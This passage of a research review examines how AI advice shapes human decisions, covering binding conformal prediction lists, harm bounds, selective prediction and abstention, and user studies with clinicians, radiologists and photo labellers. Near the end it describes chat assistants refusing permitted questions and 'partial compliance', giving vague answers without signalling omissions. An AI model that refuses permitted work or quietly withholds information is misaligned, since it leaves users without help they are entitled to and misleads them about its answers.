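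Nobody can observe how the same person would answer in the same situation both with and without the list, so measuring this harm requires an assumption. One such assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, is that a list containing the right answer never causes someone who would have been right alone to answer wrongly. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the person would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer. A designer can count such cases from people's past unaided answers, before anyone uses the system.

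Suppose people answered 200 past cases and got 152 right. The designer builds a list for each case, and 6 of the 152 right answers are missing from their lists. The estimated harm rate is 6 / 200, or 3 per cent. The method adds 1 to both numbers to guarantee a limit on the average harm in new cases, which gives 7 / 201, or 3.5 per cent. This system meets a limit of 5 per cent but not one of 1 per cent, which would allow only one right answer to be missing in the 200 cases.

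With the weaker, testable form of monotonicity, the designer can only find a range for the harm rate. A shorter list that contains the right answer should not increase errors on average, but it could still turn some right answers into wrong ones if it corrects at least as many others. These hidden harms can't outnumber the cases that people got wrong alone. If the list contains the right answer in 42 of the 48 cases people got wrong, the harm rate could be between 3 per cent (6 / 200) and 24 per cent (48 / 200). Straitouri and colleagues report that this range is often wide in practice.

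The researchers applied the method to noisy photographs like those in the comparison of binding and optional lists, using five classifiers with accuracies from 69 to 85 per cent. Every setting that narrowed the options caused some harm. The most accurate settings caused more harm than a 1 per cent limit would allow, so a designer who wanted to meet that limit had to give up some accuracy. The estimates assume counterfactual monotonicity, and the researchers advise caution about relying on this assumption where the stakes are high.

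An example from De Toni and colleagues shows how higher accuracy can come with more harm. A well-calibrated classifier assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to the labels A, B and C. When the correct label is A, the user can't tell the three apart and guesses. When it is B or C, the user chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks A.

| List | User's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
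| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

The best list leaves out A, the most likely answer, because A misleads the user. Conformal prediction could not produce this list, since it removes the least likely labels first. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They propose a faster approximate method that uses data on which labels people confuse, and it outperformed conformal prediction in simulations.

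In 100 such cases, removing A from the list corrects 24 answers, because users who would have wrongly picked A now correctly pick B or C. It also prevents about 13 correct answers, a third of the 40 cases in which A is correct. A designer who cares only about the total number of correct answers would use the list of B and C. A doctor who has promised to do no harm might not accept 13 new errors in exchange for 24 corrections, particularly if the errors affect different patients from the corrections.

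The harm limit lets designers set such a trade-off explicitly, but it counts every error as equally serious, even though missing a melanoma is worse than missing eczema. It also applies to the average, so a system could stay within the limit while causing much more harm to one group of patients than to another.

Another possible reply is to let the user set the list aside in exceptional cases. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues say in a footnote to their original proposal that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. This protects some right answers, but it makes the list optional again in those cases, so the expert has to judge when the AI is wrong.

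### When the cases change

Conformal prediction guarantees a miss rate only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested what happens when they don't. Each of their 600 participants labelled 16 photographs, with 1,000 possible labels. Some had no advice, some saw a conformal list, and the rest saw the classifier's top label or top ten labels, along with its confidence. All of them could search for any other label, so nobody had to choose from a list.

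The researchers used 25,000 ordinary photographs to set the cutoff so that the lists would miss 5 per cent of right answers. Twelve of the 16 photographs each participant saw had heavy blur, snow or frost added, unlike the calibration photographs, so the guarantee no longer applied to those twelve. Zhang and colleagues report that the lists still tended to contain the right answer about 80 per cent of the time across different selections of altered photographs, and 90 per cent of the time for the difficult ones participants saw.

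The lists still included many of the right answers because they were much longer. For the difficult altered photographs, they averaged about 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other. The table shows the estimated accuracy.

| Difficult altered photographs | No advice | Top label | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter lists (about 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
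| Longer lists (about 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal lists helped people more than the other forms of advice did, but the longer lists were no better than no advice. Although 90 per cent of the lists in both groups contained the right answer, people found it only about half the time. On altered photographs that were easy for the classifier, people did worse with the lists than with the alternatives. Their accuracy was 79.5 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for people who saw only the top label.

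If users had been required to choose from these lists, a fall from 95 to 80 per cent in the share of lists containing the right answer would have made one case in five impossible to answer correctly, instead of one in twenty. Even users who noticed could not have chosen an answer outside the list. An optional list allows them to, although many may not do so. With the altered photographs, 48 per cent of participants who had conformal lists chose every answer from them.

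Hullman and colleagues describe methods that make conformal prediction more robust to changes in the cases. Some give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, which requires knowing how the cases have changed. Others adjust the cutoff as they go, for example by lengthening the lists after several have left out the right answer. That works only if the system receives the right answers soon enough. Until it does, someone has to notice that the cases have changed. With a binding list, that job falls to the people who maintain the system, because its users can't act on what they notice.

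### Responsibility and practice

Organisations sometimes keep a person in charge of a decision to avoid the liability of leaving it to a machine. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a healthcare provider that is unwilling to refer patients for treatment without a doctor's involvement. If the doctor has to choose from a binding list, it is less clear what that involvement means. In the labelling study by Zhang and colleagues, 56 per cent of the lists for ordinary photographs contained at most one label, so a person would have had no real choice in most cases if the lists had been binding.

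Binding lists do make it easier to trace the source of an error. If the list lacked the right answer, whoever chose the miss rate and approved the system is responsible. If the list contained it, the user picked wrongly. With ordinary advice, it is often unclear whether to blame the AI for being wrong or the person for believing it.

This division works less well when the user knows that the right answer is missing from the list. A patient may have told the doctor something that isn't in the record, and the list may exclude the diagnosis that this information suggests. The doctor then has to submit a diagnosis they believe is wrong. Such private knowledge is one of the main reasons to involve an expert, and a binding list prevents experts from acting on it when they disagree most with the AI.

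Supporters of binding lists reply that professionals already accept limits of this kind. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point to aircraft systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is fair when the blocked options are almost always dangerous, but a conformal list can exclude the correct answer, at a rate the designer chooses in advance.

Users given a binding list also don't have to decide when to rely on the AI, so they may never learn how. A user who can't reject the list has little reason to notice which kinds of case it gets wrong. This may not matter while the lists remain available and reliable. None of the experiments tested how well people coped with ordinary advice after the lists were taken away. The skill would matter most in the extreme circumstances in which an expert is supposed to switch the system off, because the expert would first have to recognise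 that the lists had stopped working.

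## How do people react when an AI withholds some of its advice?

A system can also protect users from its mistakes by withholding advice that is likely to be wrong or misleading. In *selective prediction*, a filter checks each piece of advice. If the filter holds the advice back, the system abstains and the user decides alone. On match days, for instance, the navigation app might display "no recommendation" instead of sending the driver past the stadium. Unlike a binding list, abstention lets the user choose any answer. The user still has to judge the advice that the system does show.

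Some systems decide the easy cases themselves and pass the rest to a person. Researchers call this *learning to defer* when the system learns from data which cases to pass on. In other systems, a person decides every case but sees advice on only some of them.

### The assumption behind most simulations

Researchers usually evaluate selective prediction by simulation. They collect people's unaided answers and the AI's answers to the same cases, then calculate what a team would have achieved. If a person decides every case, the calculation is

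team accuracy = share shown × accuracy with advice + share withheld × accuracy alone.

Suppose a filter withholds advice on 20 of 100 cases. People with advice get 90 per cent of the other 80 right, and people working alone get 60 per cent of the 20 right. The simulated team gets 72 + 12 = 84 of the 100 cases right, or 84 per cent.

This calculation assumes that people decide cases without advice as they would if there were no AI, and that they use the remaining advice as they would if the system advised on every case. Either assumption may be wrong for real users. For example, if people who know that the AI has abstained get only half of the withheld cases right, the team scores 82 per cent. Few researchers have tested these assumptions. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), which reviews earlier systems, describes one as among the few whose designers tested them on real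 users.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested an AI that sorts photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten contain no animal, because something like wind or heat set off the camera. The AI scores how likely each photograph is to show an animal, and the system passes photographs in one range of scores to a person. The researchers chose a range that improved the system's accuracy and meant it passed on only about 1 per cent of photographs. The AI was right on 58 per cent of the photographs passed on and 98 per cent of the rest.

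The experiment used 80 of the deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right on half. Each of the 198 participants judged 20 photographs in each of four conditions, in which the message revealed that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both or neither. The table shows participants' accuracy, with the right-hand column calculated from averages in the paper.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
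|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Showing the prediction without mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Wrong predictions could change more answers because, without any message, people already agreed with the AI on 70 per cent of the photographs it got right but only 45 per cent of those it got wrong.

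Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI had deferred expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. This is a guess, because they did not measure how long people took. They also doubt that the result will hold for other data and users.

The experiment shows that the message matters, but it doesn't compare abstention with working without AI. Every participant had practised with the AI, and photographs without a message appeared alongside others that had one. The gain also applies to only a small part of the job. If the system leaves 1,000 out of 100,000 photographs to people, an improvement of 3.5 percentage points means 35 more correct answers.

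A user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that an AI can make people less accurate on the more common class by passing them an unbalanced set of cases.

### Withholding part of the advice

In the Serengeti task, the AI made one prediction per photograph, which the system either showed or hid. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied a task where the AI makes several predictions per case and the system hides only some of them. They asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each cause has its own treatment, and a patient may have any combination of them.

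Each clinician first worked through three written cases alone, then six more with an AI that scored each disease from 0 to 100. Half of these six included at least one prediction that the filter had marked as harmful. One randomly chosen group saw all the predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those marked as harmful, but still saw the rest. The table covers only the diseases whose predictions the filter had marked as harmful.

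| | Alone | Harmful advice shown | Harmful advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnoses right | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Once the filter hid the bad advice, treatment accuracy rose to 55 per cent rather than returning to 62 per cent, as a simulation would have assumed, though the gap could be due to chance. The difference from the assumption was clearer in the type of error. Unneeded treatments fell back to their original level, but clinicians missed 42 per cent of needed treatments, as many as when they saw the harmful advice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one.

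The evidence for this effect is weaker than it appears from the treatment figures. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had registered as their main outcome before the study, recovered almost completely. The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference from working alone.

Withholding still looks worthwhile if the goal is overall accuracy. For diseases where the filter let the prediction through, treatment accuracy was 76 per cent for people working alone, 81 per cent for those who saw every prediction and 83 per cent for those with the filter. Combining these figures with those for the withheld predictions, weighted by the number of each, gives overall accuracy of roughly 73, 75 and 77 per cent respectively.

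A filter used in practice would probably do worse. The researchers built theirs from the patients' known diagnoses so that they could study the response to abstention separately from the filter's mistakes. It withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about 11 per cent of those 28 were right. The Serengeti filter used only the AI's scores, and the AI was right on 58 per cent of the photographs that the filter deferred. A filter like that would withhold a good deal of correct advice from clinicians.

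### Why silence may look like "no disease"

Before continuing, the clinicians had to confirm that when the AI deferred, it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Their diagnoses still shifted towards "no". Compared with working alone, they wrongly diagnosed fewer diseases (21 per cent against 28) but missed more (46 against 39), as if they needed stronger evidence to diagnose a disease when the AI had deferred.

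Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. Some clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the AI had found no disease, despite the instructions. Others may have given more weight to the diseases that the AI scored because these came to mind more easily. Suppose the AI marks heart failure as likely and COPD as unlikely, and defers on pneumonia. Heart failure would explain the patient's breathlessness, so a clinician may stop looking, although the patient could also have pneumonia.

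Taking silence as a good sign is often sensible. A driver who sees jam warnings on some roads and none on others can reasonably expect the others to be clear. Whether the inference is sound depends on when the system abstains:

odds after silence = odds before silence × (abstention rate with the disease / abstention rate without it).

Suppose a clinician thinks a patient has a 40 per cent chance of having pneumonia, or odds of 0.67, and the AI then abstains. If it abstains equally often for patients with and without pneumonia, the odds stay the same. If it abstains for 10 per cent of those with pneumonia and 30 per cent of those without, the odds fall to 0.22, a probability of 18 per cent. Users seldom know these rates, so they have to guess how much an abstention should change their estimate.

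Familiarity with AI may reduce the harm from withholding advice. When the AI withheld advice, the share of needed treatments missed rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had not used such a tool in practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Treatment accuracy recovered fully in the experienced group. The researchers did not test the difference between the groups for statistical significance. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so something other than experience with AI may explain the difference.

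### How abstention affects the use of later advice

The second assumption in the simulations is about the advice people do see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested it with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Each had two equally good answers and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants answered, saw a message from the AI, and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

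One group received advice on every problem. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when it judged that this would help. In fact, it withheld advice on two problems chosen at random from the third to the sixth, showing only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two problems, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

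| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention clearly affected self-rated experts differently from everyone else. The self-rated experts accepted more advice after the AI had abstained. Everyone else accepted less, but that decrease was not statistically significant in the main model, so it may be due to chance.

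Abstention seems to have done more to prevent a decline in experts' acceptance of advice than to raise it. When an expert's first answer was wrong, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention (57 per cent with constant advice and 61 per cent with abstention). Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41 per cent with constant advice and was 67 per cent with abstention.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that experts tire of weighing each recommendation against their own judgement. Experts who had experienced abstention reported a lower mental burden than those who had not (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), while other participants reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only 2.3 of the about 15 percentage points of extra acceptance among experts. They measured burden after the task, so following or rejecting the advice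 may also have influenced people's answers.

The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment mainly measures whether people accept advice, not whether they can tell good advice from bad. A person who switched from one good answer to the other neither gained nor lost. Experts' final answers did improve, but anything that made them accept more advice would have tended to do that. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, the same greater willingness to accept its advice could have increased overreliance.

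### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that withholds advice selectively rather than at random. Participants estimated the chance that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would miss a court date or be arrested again. The system compared each estimate with an algorithm's and showed the algorithm's estimate only when it predicted that estimate would be more accurate. It learned to make this prediction from 6,250 estimates that people made in an earlier experiment.

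The 1,096 participants each assessed 50 defendants under one of five arrangements. Their score on each case was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 40 per cent scores 0.64 if the defendant broke the terms and 0.84 if not. The last column gives the share of conflicting advice that people adopted exactly.

| When advice appeared | Average score | Advice adopted |
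|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| On random cases | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| On every case | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

Results were better when the system chose when to advise than when it advised every time, although it showed its advice in only 37 per cent of cases. Withholding advice at random did not improve results, even though people adopted a far larger share of the advice they saw, so greater acceptance helps only if the system shows the right advice.

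Noti and Chen call the stronger response to rarer advice a *scarcity effect*. Within the random group, people who received advice less often were more likely to adopt it, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The system also gave no advice when a person's estimate matched the algorithm's, so people who thought like the algorithm saw less advice and may have found it easier to accept. In the finance experiment, abstention did not make experts more confident in the AI's recommendations, so scarcity may not explain the result there.

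The learned system's advice also came with a warning that the person's current estimate was "likely to have high error", so participants could infer that their estimate was fine when no message appeared. The random group saw only the algorithm's figure. Some of the learned system's advantage may therefore come from its message.

When the system gave no advice, it took the person's first estimate as final, so its silence could not change the answer on that case. This design removes much of the problem faced by the clinicians, who saw that the system was silent before they decided. The drawback is that everyone must first do the work unaided. The type of error changed here too. If an estimate above 30 per cent counts as high risk, people with the learned system wrongly labelled fewer defendants as high risk than people with constant advice did (23 per cent against 38), but missed more of those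 who went on to break their terms (51 per cent against 42).

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, put the choice of when to advise into a general rule:

value of showing advice = error rate without it − error rate with it.

If people are wrong on 30 per cent of one kind of case without advice and 18 per cent with it, the value of showing the advice is 12 percentage points. If advice raises errors from 10 to 14 per cent on another kind of case, its value is negative and the system should withhold it. When the system can advise on only a limited number of cases, it should choose those where advice has the highest value. The method estimates both error rates from real people's decisions, but it assumes that a person's decision depends only on the information shown for that case. It therefore leaves out most of what people might infer when the system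 gives no advice, or from earlier cases where it gave none.

In two user studies, the learned rule did at least as well as letting people choose when to see the information. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that its advantage varied partly because people follow information less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a similar difference. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically on half the pairs and could ask for it on the other half. They asked about a quarter of the time, and followed verdicts they had requested more than those shown automatically. By not asking, they avoided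 some of the AI's mistakes but also missed its help on pairs it got right. Overall accuracy barely changed.

In the last experiment, 86 people first answered some pairs alone, then saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. The table compares this with showing the verdict from the start. Figures are percentages of all decisions.

| | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
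|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict they saw | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no verdict | – | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

People who saw the AI contradict them were good at telling who was right. They switched to the AI's verdict 59 per cent of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own answer 84 per cent of the time when it was wrong. This gives a relative AI reliance of 0.59 and a relative self-reliance of 0.84, a sum of 1.43. But nothing prompted people to reconsider when they and the AI had made the same mistake. Including those cases, final answers matched a wrong verdict slightly more often than when everyone saw the verdict from the start (2.82 per cent against 2.12). The difference in overall accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

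Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. In the last experiment, people agreed with right verdicts less often when they saw only the verdicts they had already contradicted. That selection makes the comparison uneven, and across all pairs, rejections of right verdicts fell. The evidence for underreliance is clearer in the first experiment, where people who did not ask for advice made more mistakes on pairs the AI would have got right.

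### What silence meant in each experiment

The experiments seem to disagree partly because the same silence gave people different information.

| Experiment | What silence could reasonably mean | Could people still change their answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues, deferral mentioned | The case is hard for the AI | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Nothing about whether the disease is present | Yes |
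| Wolczynski and colleagues | Advice would not help here | Yes |
| Noti and Chen, learned system | The person's estimate is probably good enough | No |
| Kokje and colleagues, last experiment | The AI agrees with the person | No |

In the face-matching task, a person who knew the rule could work out the AI's verdict from its silence, so the system didn't really hide anything. In the finance experiment, the stated reason for abstaining was misleading because the AI abstained at random. How a designer explains abstention therefore affects what people conclude from it. Telling people that the AI is unsure encourages them to look more closely, while telling them that it has nothing to add may discourage them from doing so.

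When an AI withholds all its advice, the person has to consider the whole case, but when two of three scores remain, the person can base the decision on those two alone. This could explain why abstention helped with the photographs but led to missed treatments in the clinical cases. The explanation is unproven because the two studies also differed in their participants, their tasks and the quality of their filters.

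"Expertise" also meant different things. The clinicians who coped best when the AI withheld advice had used AI tools before. The finance participants who responded best were confident in their own knowledge, and the accuracy of their first answers made no clear difference to the effect. Results also varied with formal training. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points of treatment accuracy when they saw harmful advice and regained 13 when the filter withheld it, while physicians lost 10 and regained 2. Both groups missed about 10 points more of the needed treatments than when working alone.

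None of these studies describes telling participants the right answers during the main task. Participants could learn what it meant when the AI withheld advice only from the instructions or from experience outside the task. A clinician who took "the model defers to you" as a sign that the patient was healthy would have finished the study without finding out how often that was wrong.

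## Does filtering make it harder to learn where an AI fails?

Users learn where an AI fails partly by seeing its mistakes, so a filter that is good at withholding wrong advice could make them safer but less able to judge the advice that still reaches them. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by filtering an AI's advice, telling people the outcomes and measuring what they learned about its errors. In the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, for example, the AI abstained at random and participants never found out the right answers. The arguments on both sides therefore rest on arithmetic and on research into related problems.

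### What a filter does to the evidence

The example below uses invented figures and the Marvin payoffs (the user gains 4 cents for accepting right advice and loses 16 for accepting wrong advice). An AI is right on 80 per cent of objects and always wrong on the other 20 per cent, which are small circles. A filter withholds 90 per cent of its wrong outputs and 5 per cent of its right ones, and the user presses "compute" whenever there is no advice.

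| Per 1,000 objects | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice shown | 800 | 760 |
| Wrong advice shown | 200 | 20 |
| No advice | 0 | 220 |
| Share of shown advice that is right | 80% | 97.4% |
| Average earnings, user accepts everything | 0 cents | 2.72 cents |
| Average earnings, user knows the rule | 3.2 cents | 3.04 cents |

The filter helps a novice a great deal, but it costs an expert 0.16 cents per object because it withholds 40 pieces of correct advice that the expert would have accepted.

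Filtering also removes most of the evidence of where the AI fails. Only one piece of advice in 39 is wrong after filtering, and in a game of 150 rounds the user would see about 3 errors instead of 30. The user also has less reason to look for a pattern, because knowing the rule is worth 0.32 cents per object with the filter, compared with 3.2 cents without it.

Whether the filter leaves a user worse off depends on how quickly they would have learned without it. Suppose someone needs to see five errors to work out the rule for when the AI fails. Without the filter, they break even for about 25 objects while they learn, then earn 3.2 cents per object. With the filter, learning takes about 250 objects, but they earn 2.72 cents per object from the start. The unfiltered learner catches up after about 167 objects and stays slightly ahead. A user who would never have found the rule is better off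 with the filter for as long as it works.

### A blurred rule

Most real weak spots are less clear-cut than "always fails on small circles". If the AI gets 85 out of 100 small circles wrong, the filter lets through an average of 8.5 of the 85 wrong outputs and 14.25 of the 15 right ones, so only 37 per cent of the small-circle advice that users see is wrong.

This makes the rule harder to notice. In the terms of the Marvin experiments, the errors have become more stochastic, and 37 per cent is well below the lowest error rate those experiments tested on cases covered by the rule (70 per cent). Overriding the advice on small circles is still the better policy, because 63 per cent accuracy is below the 80 per cent needed to break even at these payoffs, and each acceptance loses about 3.5 cents on average. But experience may suggest otherwise to users, since they will usually be right when they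 accept the advice.

For any type of object, the effect of the filter is

odds of error after filtering = odds of error before × (share of wrong outputs shown / share of right outputs shown).

Here the last factor is 0.10 / 0.95, so the filter divides the odds of an error by 9.5. Users should still override the advice on types of object where the AI's unfiltered error rate is above about 70 per cent. Where that rate is between 20 and 70 per cent, they should now accept advice that they should have overridden without the filter. An experienced user who has learned to reject the AI's advice on a type of object it gets wrong half the time will therefore be too cautious once a filter like this is added.

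The formula assumes that the filter catches errors equally well on every type of object. A filter that relies on the AI's own confidence would not do this, because it would let through the errors the AI is most confident about.

### Silent and announced filters

A filter is silent if the user does not find out that it has withheld anything, as might happen if the system sends the withheld cases to a colleague. In the illustration, the user would then see 780 objects, only 20 of them small circles, and might never think to watch small circles as a separate category.

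If the filter announces each abstention, the user sees all 1,000 objects, and 220 of them carry a message such as "no advice". Of these, 180 are small circles. Nine in ten small circles get the message, compared with one in twenty of the other objects. That pattern should be easier to spot than 20 scattered errors, and the user loses nothing by observing it. An announced filter can therefore replace much of the evidence it removes.

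However, the message marks where the filter detects likely errors, and users can still misread the advice it lets through. Someone who has noticed that the system often abstains on small circles may conclude that it must be sure when it does give advice on one. If the AI always fails on small circles, all of this advice is wrong. Even an announced abstention can mislead users. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more diseases when the AI abstained.

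The nearest experimental comparison used coloured balls rather than AI advice. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each of 186 students a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red and the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls. It showed the student every red ball it drew, but each blue ball had only a 10 per cent chance of being shown. The student then guessed how many of the 100 balls were red. If red balls stand for right advice and blue balls for wrong advice, this procedure is almost the same as the filter in the illustration.

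| What students knew | Guesses of 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% |
| Some balls were hidden | 53.1% |
| The exact rule for hiding them | 31.3% |

Each number of red balls was equally likely, so about 33 per cent of guesses should have been 60. Telling students that some balls were hidden made little difference, while telling them the rule removed the bias. Students became more confident as the rounds went on, and those who did not know the rule were as confident as those who did.

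People who know how information was filtered may still fail to account for what they didn't see. In an experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), people estimated the average of six random numbers. They saw one number, guessed whether the average was high or low, and then saw mainly the numbers that fitted their guess. They knew how the computer chose what to show and had passed a test on it, but many still averaged only the numbers on the screen. This happened more often when the calculation was more complicated. A reminder to think about the numbers they did not see cut the neglect by about half. An interface could show a similar reminder, such as a running count of withheld advice by type of case, though nobody seems to have tested one. *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* found that people also rely too heavily on the visible sample when a limit cuts off part of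 the data, as often happens in managing stock.

All three experiments asked people to judge a whole population from a selected part of it. A user deciding whether to accept filtered advice instead needs to know how often filtered advice is right, and can judge that from the visible record. Advice that passes the filter is right 97.4 per cent of the time, while the AI alone is right 80 per cent of the time. Confusing the two figures does no harm until the filter changes or the user uses the same AI without it.

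### Rare errors are easy to miss

The errors that get through may be harder to catch because they are rare. Automation researchers use the term *complacency* for when an operator checks a system less often than they should and misses a failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises evidence that this is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

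Rarity has a similar effect on visual search. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that people reading mammograms missed cancers when 1 per cent of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers when half did. *The message matters* cites estimates that initial screening misses 20 to 40 per cent of breast cancers, partly because they are rare.

Adding more checkers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but there were exceptions. In one condition, 10 per cent of the items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them, so a larger group did not miss fewer.

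These studies are about tumours and other targets rather than wrong advice, so they support the worry about filtering only by analogy. Even if users do miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a filter can still reduce the number they accept. Suppose users accept 30 per cent of wrong advice when errors are common and 60 per cent when they are rare. They would accept 60 of the 200 errors without the filter and 12 of the 20 errors with it. Even a user who stopped checking would accept only 20. A filter that removes 90 per cent of errors can increase the number a user accepts only if the user was already catching more than 90 per cent of them.

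People may also rely too little on a highly accurate system. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research showing that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. For such users, the main drawback of filtering would be that they still reject good advice.

Recent studies of AI tools show that people can become less attentive where errors are hard to see. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, many readers assumed that the developers had tuned the software to find nearly every aneurysm. They thought their job was to reject its false alarms, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed.

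*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. Seeing a failure could prompt them to start checking properly again, though the effect did not always last. A filter that removes visible failures also takes away these prompts to check.

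### When someone changes or removes the filter

In the illustration, removing the filter cuts the earnings of a user who accepts everything from 2.72 cents per object to nothing, while the earnings of a user who knows the rule about small circles rise from 3.04 cents to 3.2. Knowing the rule is therefore worth 0.32 cents per object with the filter and ten times as much without it.

If the developer loosens the filter so that it withholds only half of the wrong outputs, the shown advice is right 88 per cent of the time, and a user who accepts all of it earns 1.44 cents, about half as much as before.

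The compatibility score for updates would not show either problem, because all the advice that was right before the change is still right after it, which gives a perfect score of 1. The harm comes from wrong advice in cases where the AI used to give no advice. Developers who change a filter would need to count those cases separately, and users would need to know about the change even though the model is the same. The same applies when people move to another product that uses the same model without the filter.

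*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that resembles removing a filter. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct, suggestion right | Ratings correct, suggestion wrong |
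|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compares how the same readers responded to right and wrong suggestions, so it does not separate the effect of starting with a short run of perfect advice from the effect of bad advice in general. It does show that even experts were bad at resisting the errors that came after that run.

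Once the filter is gone, errors in the illustration occur on one in every 5 objects instead of one in every 50. Users who see outcomes promptly should notice the change, but those who don't can judge the AI only by its earlier record and may need a warning instead. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias, with no sign that the benefit depended on whether the AI's errors were false alarms or misses. However, the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

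### Refusals in chat assistants

Chat assistants withhold answers that are too likely to be wrong and answers that the developer does not permit, for example because they could help someone cause harm. A refusal of the second kind is not evidence about accuracy, since an assistant may refuse a question about explosives that it could answer correctly. A user who counts that refusal as a failure may conclude that the assistant is bad at chemistry and reject its good advice on a homework problem.

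Most studies of refusals measure how people feel about them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), people found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) similarly concludes from several user studies that people generally prefer refusals that give reasons and offer alternatives.

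*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared full compliance with four ways of withholding an answer. Each of the 480 participants rated eight responses, after reading a harmless or harmful motive for each request. A direct refusal just declined, an explained refusal added a reason, and a redirection offered something related. *Partial compliance* gave vague, general information without indicating that anything was missing.

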